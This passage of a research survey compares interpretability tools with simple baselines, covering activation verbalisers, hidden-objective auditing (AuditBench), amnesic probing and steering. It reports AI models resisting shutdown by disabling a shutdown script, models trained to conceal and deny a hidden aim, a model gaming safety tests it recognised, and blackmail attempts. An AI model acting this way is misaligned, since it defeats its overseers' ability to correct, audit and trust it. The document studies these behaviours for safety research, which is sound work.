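Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When Llama answered from these reconstructions, it again averaged 64% across the six kinds of question. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and using its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser knowledge that the model whose activations it was reading lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer. High scores on such benchmarks therefore do not show that a verbaliser has read anything beyond the text, although on other tasks it may have. Denamganaï notes that verbalisers called activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

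A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. The first describes an activation in English, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards them when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original. Because training never compares a true description with a false one, Denamganaï predicted that the descriptions would identify the right activation without separating true claims about it from false ones.

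He tested this on one released pair of models that describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a stand-in for a human reader, he rebuilt a vector from each candidate description and measured how close it was to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the original description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The vector from the original was closer in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in the original description, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The vector from the original was closer than those from the altered versions only 60.2% of the time.

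The second result comes from 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%. The descriptions may therefore carry a modest signal about truth or none. If the true rate is 60.2%, a study would need about 120 conversations to have an 80% chance of excluding 50%.

The measure also responds more to wording than to truth. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. So a true description in new words would usually score worse than a false one in the original words.

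Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. If one already contained an invented detail, replacing that detail with another would not test whether the method detects truth. He also chose claims that can be checked against the conversation. A transcript monitor might therefore get nearly all of them right, but he did not test one. The results show a weakness on easy claims, but they do not show how well such descriptions would reveal a plan or an intention that the text does not mention.

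### Searching for a trained-in aim

An auditor looking for a hidden aim can do more than read one transcript. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to deny having this aim. Reward models grade answers during training. Four teams of auditors who did not know the aim then tried to find it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

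Interpretability helped, but according to Denamganaï, semantic search over the training data was a strong baseline. Semantic search converts a query and every document into vectors and returns the documents closest to the query in meaning. It works well if some training documents describe the behaviour, because an auditor can find and read them. An auditor without the training data could not use it, and it would probably work less well for an aim that no document mentions.

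*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that researchers can repeat the exercise many times. The targets are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as defending Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

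| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat and raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Chat and sampling of the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Chat and control of how replies begin, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Chat and any one of these three, without generated prompts | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

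The three best tools use only text, and another model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, so much of their advantage came from them. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts. A fairer comparison would generate prompts for them in the same way.

The effect of the five activation-based tools, which included steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target models. For models trained on documents about the behaviour, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, and lowered it by 3.5 points when they had the stronger kind. For models trained on example conversations, the changes were +0.9 points with the weaker kind and −3.8 points with the stronger. The average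 change over all four groups was close to zero, in large part because honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have. The other four tools raised the success rate by about 3 points on average.

A gain over chat does not show that reading activations beats reading text. For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In one group, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator found it in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the text-based tools. The activations were informative, but suitable prompts made the behaviour just as easy to find.

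Success also depends on what the investigator does with the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those latents.

Training also affects how easily tools can read a behaviour from activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the same behaviour about equally often. The success of activation-based tools still varied widely, and the tools often did worse when the model learned the behaviour during a stage of its ordinary training. A hidden aim that arose in ordinary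 training might therefore be harder to find from activations than those in *AuditBench*.

The text-based tools may also have benefited from how the target models were trained. Raw text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing, perhaps because these models had learned the behaviour from raw text. On models that were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

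## What can a simple baseline not explain away?

In *AuditBench*, well-chosen questions exposed some hidden behaviours as often as tools that read activations did. The tools were therefore unnecessary for that task, but they may still have read the activations correctly. The implications of a tie depend on the claim and on what the comparison could have detected.

### Refuted, redundant or untested

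A control refutes a claim when the effect persists without its supposed cause. For example, concept injections made Llama 3.1 8B lean towards "yes" just as much on unrelated factual questions as on questions about the injection, so the shift is not evidence that the model detected them. The control refutes only that explanation of the shift. The model might still detect injections in a way the test did not measure.

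A finding is redundant when a simpler method gives the same result. Suppose a direction measures how strongly a model favours its answer, and later layers convert that into the answer's probability. A probe on the direction will then predict errors about as well as the probability itself, which is what we should expect if the model uses the direction. The more completely a signal determines the output, the less a probe on that signal can improve on predictions made from the output, so evidence that the model uses a signal can also be evidence that probing it adds little.

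A comparison with too little data, or the wrong data, doesn't test a claim. A difference that isn't statistically significant does not show that two methods are equal. To show redundancy, researchers should choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.03 in AUROC, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 meets this test, but one from −0.07 to 0.14, roughly the DECOY result for the probe against entropy, is too wide to show whether the methods differ by an amount that matters.

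The table shows what a well-powered tie implies for each kind of claim.

| The internal finding ties with | Presence | Use | Mechanism | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the prompt's words | Stands, but the words may be all that is present | Untested | Untested | Redundant |
| Fitted output probabilities | Stands | Untested, and a used signal could produce the tie | Untested | Redundant once the output is available |
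| A plain probe, compared with a more complex method | Stands | Untested | Untested | Redundant for that label |
| The same shift on control questions | Untested | Refuted, if the claim predicts a specific effect | Refuted, on the same condition | Redundant, if correcting for the bias gives the same gain |
| A plain instruction, compared with steering | Untested | Untested, since the instruction may work through the same direction | Untested | Redundant where users can change the prompt |
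| A random edit of the same size | Untested | Refuted as the explanation of the edit's effect | Refuted, on the same condition | Redundant |

Control questions and random edits can refute a claim because they remove the supposed cause and show whether the effect remains. A rival predictor leaves the model unchanged, so the predictor's accuracy is not evidence about what the model uses.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

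A linear probe's accuracy can understate or overstate how much a network uses a piece of information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects changed the predicted count, although a linear probe could read the count only weakly from them. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching them had little effect. A plausible explanation is that the count had by then moved to the token the network uses to make its prediction.

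A probe can also be accurate at too many layers to show where a model uses something. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, editing activations along one direction had its largest effect at layer 5. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the same direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15. The probe's accuracy was perfect at layer 5, but it did not show whether an edit there would work.

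### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Amnesic probing tests for use directly. It removes a property from a model's activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, whose activations have 768 entries. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, and removed whatever lay along the classifier's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

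$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new classifier on the edited activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the main experiment, they edited the final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy before the edit was 94%.

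One control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. Another retrained the output layer with the true labels as extra input. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
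| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but not used. The probe detected them with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the last step.

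Part of speech mattered, mostly for function words. When the researchers hid the words from BERT and removed the 12 tags, its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves little information of any kind, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. Restoring the true labels brought accuracy back to only 74%, so the edit had also removed other information.

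Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. They found a rank correlation close to zero, but they tested only six properties. A rank correlation across so few has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the general claim is untested. The result for phrase boundaries is enough to support the narrower claim that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

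### When the removal takes too much

The main objection is that the probe's direction may contain more than the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how this can produce false evidence of use. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds a person's profession and the second their gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first entry alone. Because gender and profession are correlated in the training data, a gender probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

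Two people of the same profession but different genders have the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the probe's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2), so the classifier now assigns the two people different professions. Its accuracy falls even though it never used gender, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the gender entry alone separates the training cases perfectly. The profession entry can still widen the gap between the two groups, and a probe trained to maximise that gap will use it. In their experiments, stronger correlations led INLP to remove more of the features the main task needed, until the classifier did no better than chance.

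*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT study with two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after removing the property's directions, then after removing the same number of random directions.

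| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | 45 tags (%) | 12 tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this replication, removing two of the three properties with INLP did less damage than random removal, so those results are not evidence that the model uses these properties. With the gentler methods, removing a property always did more damage than random removal. But the drop for grammatical relations shrank from 85 percentage points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop was probably collateral damage.

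The gentler methods also made the random control easier to beat. Forty-one random directions out of 768 contain only about 5% of the variation in the activations, while directions that separate word classes may contain much more. Removing 41 directions that separate the words by some irrelevant property would be a stricter control. The new methods also don't solve the problem of correlated properties. If most nurses in the data are women, the difference between the average activations for women and men will include some information about nursing.

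The model may also recover a removed property from information that a linear method leaves behind. After Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points.

Smaller edits can show which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke a truth probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder latents, then ranked the latents by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about 2.

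Ablating latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating the same number of latents that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random latents changed 1%. On held-out data, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% for the shared latents and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. We should expect some gap, because the researchers chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. A more informative result is that the probe-only latents shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones but had less effect on the model.

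Even the shared latents may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues reasonably take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control, but latents that promote the answer "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern.

### Does a probe count as interpretability?

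When an interpretability method loses to a baseline, the lesson depends partly on whether the baseline is itself a form of interpretability. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Sam Marks reserves the term for techniques that "rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". A probe that only classifies inputs doesn't qualify, because nobody has to understand what it detects. It may qualify once someone examines what it responds to, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they found that their probe responded to punctuation.

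According to Marks, a strong baseline can show that a task was easier than it looked, which makes a tool's success on it less impressive. It can also show that interpretability beats ordinary methods less often than researchers had thought. He puts the success of semantic search in the auditing exercise almost entirely in the second category, because it shows that people can understand training data without looking inside the model. When a plain probe exposes a misleading cue, credit mostly shifts from autoencoders to other interpretability methods.

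Marks treats the sparse probes' loss to plain probes as evidence against interpretability as a whole, because a plain probe used as a classifier is ordinary machine learning. The strongest argument for this view is that the task came with plenty of labelled examples, which is when ordinary training does best. On this view, the loss shows that the researchers chose a task where understanding the model offers little advantage.

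A DeepMind researcher replied that autoencoders had also failed at other tasks, such as making models forget information. Marks accepts that defects in autoencoders count against them specifically. For example, the autoencoders in the probing study discarded information, and the choice of task cannot explain that loss.

In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks asks researchers to beat the best baseline in a "fair fight", on a task, possibly artificial, whose goal doesn't refer to interpretability. For example, they should compare a new way to make a model more honest with instructing it to be honest, putting examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the same data. He likens an untested insight to early saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but which looked just as convincing when the network's weights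 were random.

### The case for trying the simplest method first

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends starting every project with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and developing something more complex only after these have failed. The recommendation draws on the team's own experience of spending much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. The team learned far more from tests on actual tasks.

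In the team's main example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. It received a message that it would shut down after requesting the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

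The experiment didn't require looking inside the model, and a study of its activations might have taken much more work and time to reach the same answer. But the result doesn't rule out that the model valued finishing its task above a polite request and below an absolute order, since such a model would also have complied. The prompt change shows what stops the behaviour in this setting, while the evidence that the model was confused comes mostly from its written reasoning. In follow-up work by others, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

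Critics such as Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, object that scoring interpretability research by task performance misses the aim of understanding models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, since each test reveals little and the results may mislead. He argues that someone who understands why a safety method works can also predict when it will stop working, which a score on today's models cannot show. Such predictions matter if future systems differ greatly from current ones.

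Gao still favours measurement. He proposes replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from a verbal explanation and checking whether the model still performs well. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. He cites circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the name task, whose circuit has 26 attention heads. But the smaller circuits come from models that his team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

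A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible because no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that components that compensate for each other undermine even partial explanations. Another critic, commenting on the DeepMind post, argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of mechanics or evolution before Newton or Darwin developed the theories. In a smaller example from machine learning, *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* credits the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, with leading to better designs for a different kind of language model. A comparison with a probe on a labelled task would not have shown this benefit.

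The two sides partly agree. Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity-driven work may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. It also accepts a correct, non-trivial prediction as a test of understanding. For instance, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. That prediction can be correct even if a cleverly worded prompt has the same effect. A new method should therefore be tested by whether it beats a baseline, but a claim about how the model works needs a prediction that doesn't also follow from rival claims.

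### Finding something nobody had labelled

Autoencoders have revealed concepts that nobody had thought to label, which a plain probe cannot do. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using one to study false answers when they found latents that seemed active only for people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers about unfamiliar names or respond "I don't know" to easy questions.

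This shows unlabelled discovery, and the steering results check it without relying on the latents' labels. But it does not show that only an autoencoder could have made the discovery. In the exchange with Marks, another researcher described autoencoders as closer to clustering than to a list of the model's true concepts, and saw no clear evidence that they generate better hypotheses than text-only methods.

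### Removing a cue that the data cannot isolate

Suppose every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier that detects pneumonia and one that detects the hospital will both label every training image correctly, so more training on these labels cannot favour the one that detects pneumonia. Choosing between them requires further information. An interpretability method could supply it by finding the parts of the network that respond to the hospital and letting a person remove them.

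SHIFT did this for gender, but deleting gendered words worked about as well. Marks concedes that collecting biographies of male nurses and female professors would work better than SHIFT for a team that could do so.

Helena Casademunt and colleagues got a more promising result by ablating unwanted concepts from a model's activations while fine-tuning it. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, a model trained with their method learned to write such code but was up to ten times less misaligned than one given standard training on the same data. The result shows that researchers can influence what a model learns without changing the data. But the comparison is with standard training, so a method that ignores the activations might work just as well.

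One commenter doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since a team with the resources for interpretability could also create better data. That objection is good for X-rays and biographies, but weaker when nobody can tell which examples would help. For example, a model might report either what it believes or what it expects its users to believe. Collecting cases where the two differ is useless unless someone can check which one the model reported.

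### When the output stops being informative

Baselines that rely on a model's text or probabilities work least well when the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

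This is the most practical demonstration so far that internal access can reveal behaviour that a standard test misses. In the FIBS experiment, probes also distinguished a lie from an identical honest denial, so both results show that activations can provide information that outputs don't. Both used simple methods, so they are evidence for looking inside the model but not for using more elaborate tools.

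The figure of 8% is harder to interpret. The vector might contain concepts related to misconduct as well as to testing, so subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but important to check. The choice of vector clearly mattered, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours in question. A useful control would be to subtract the same vector in situations the model already believes are real. If misconduct rises there too, awareness of being tested cannot explain the increase.
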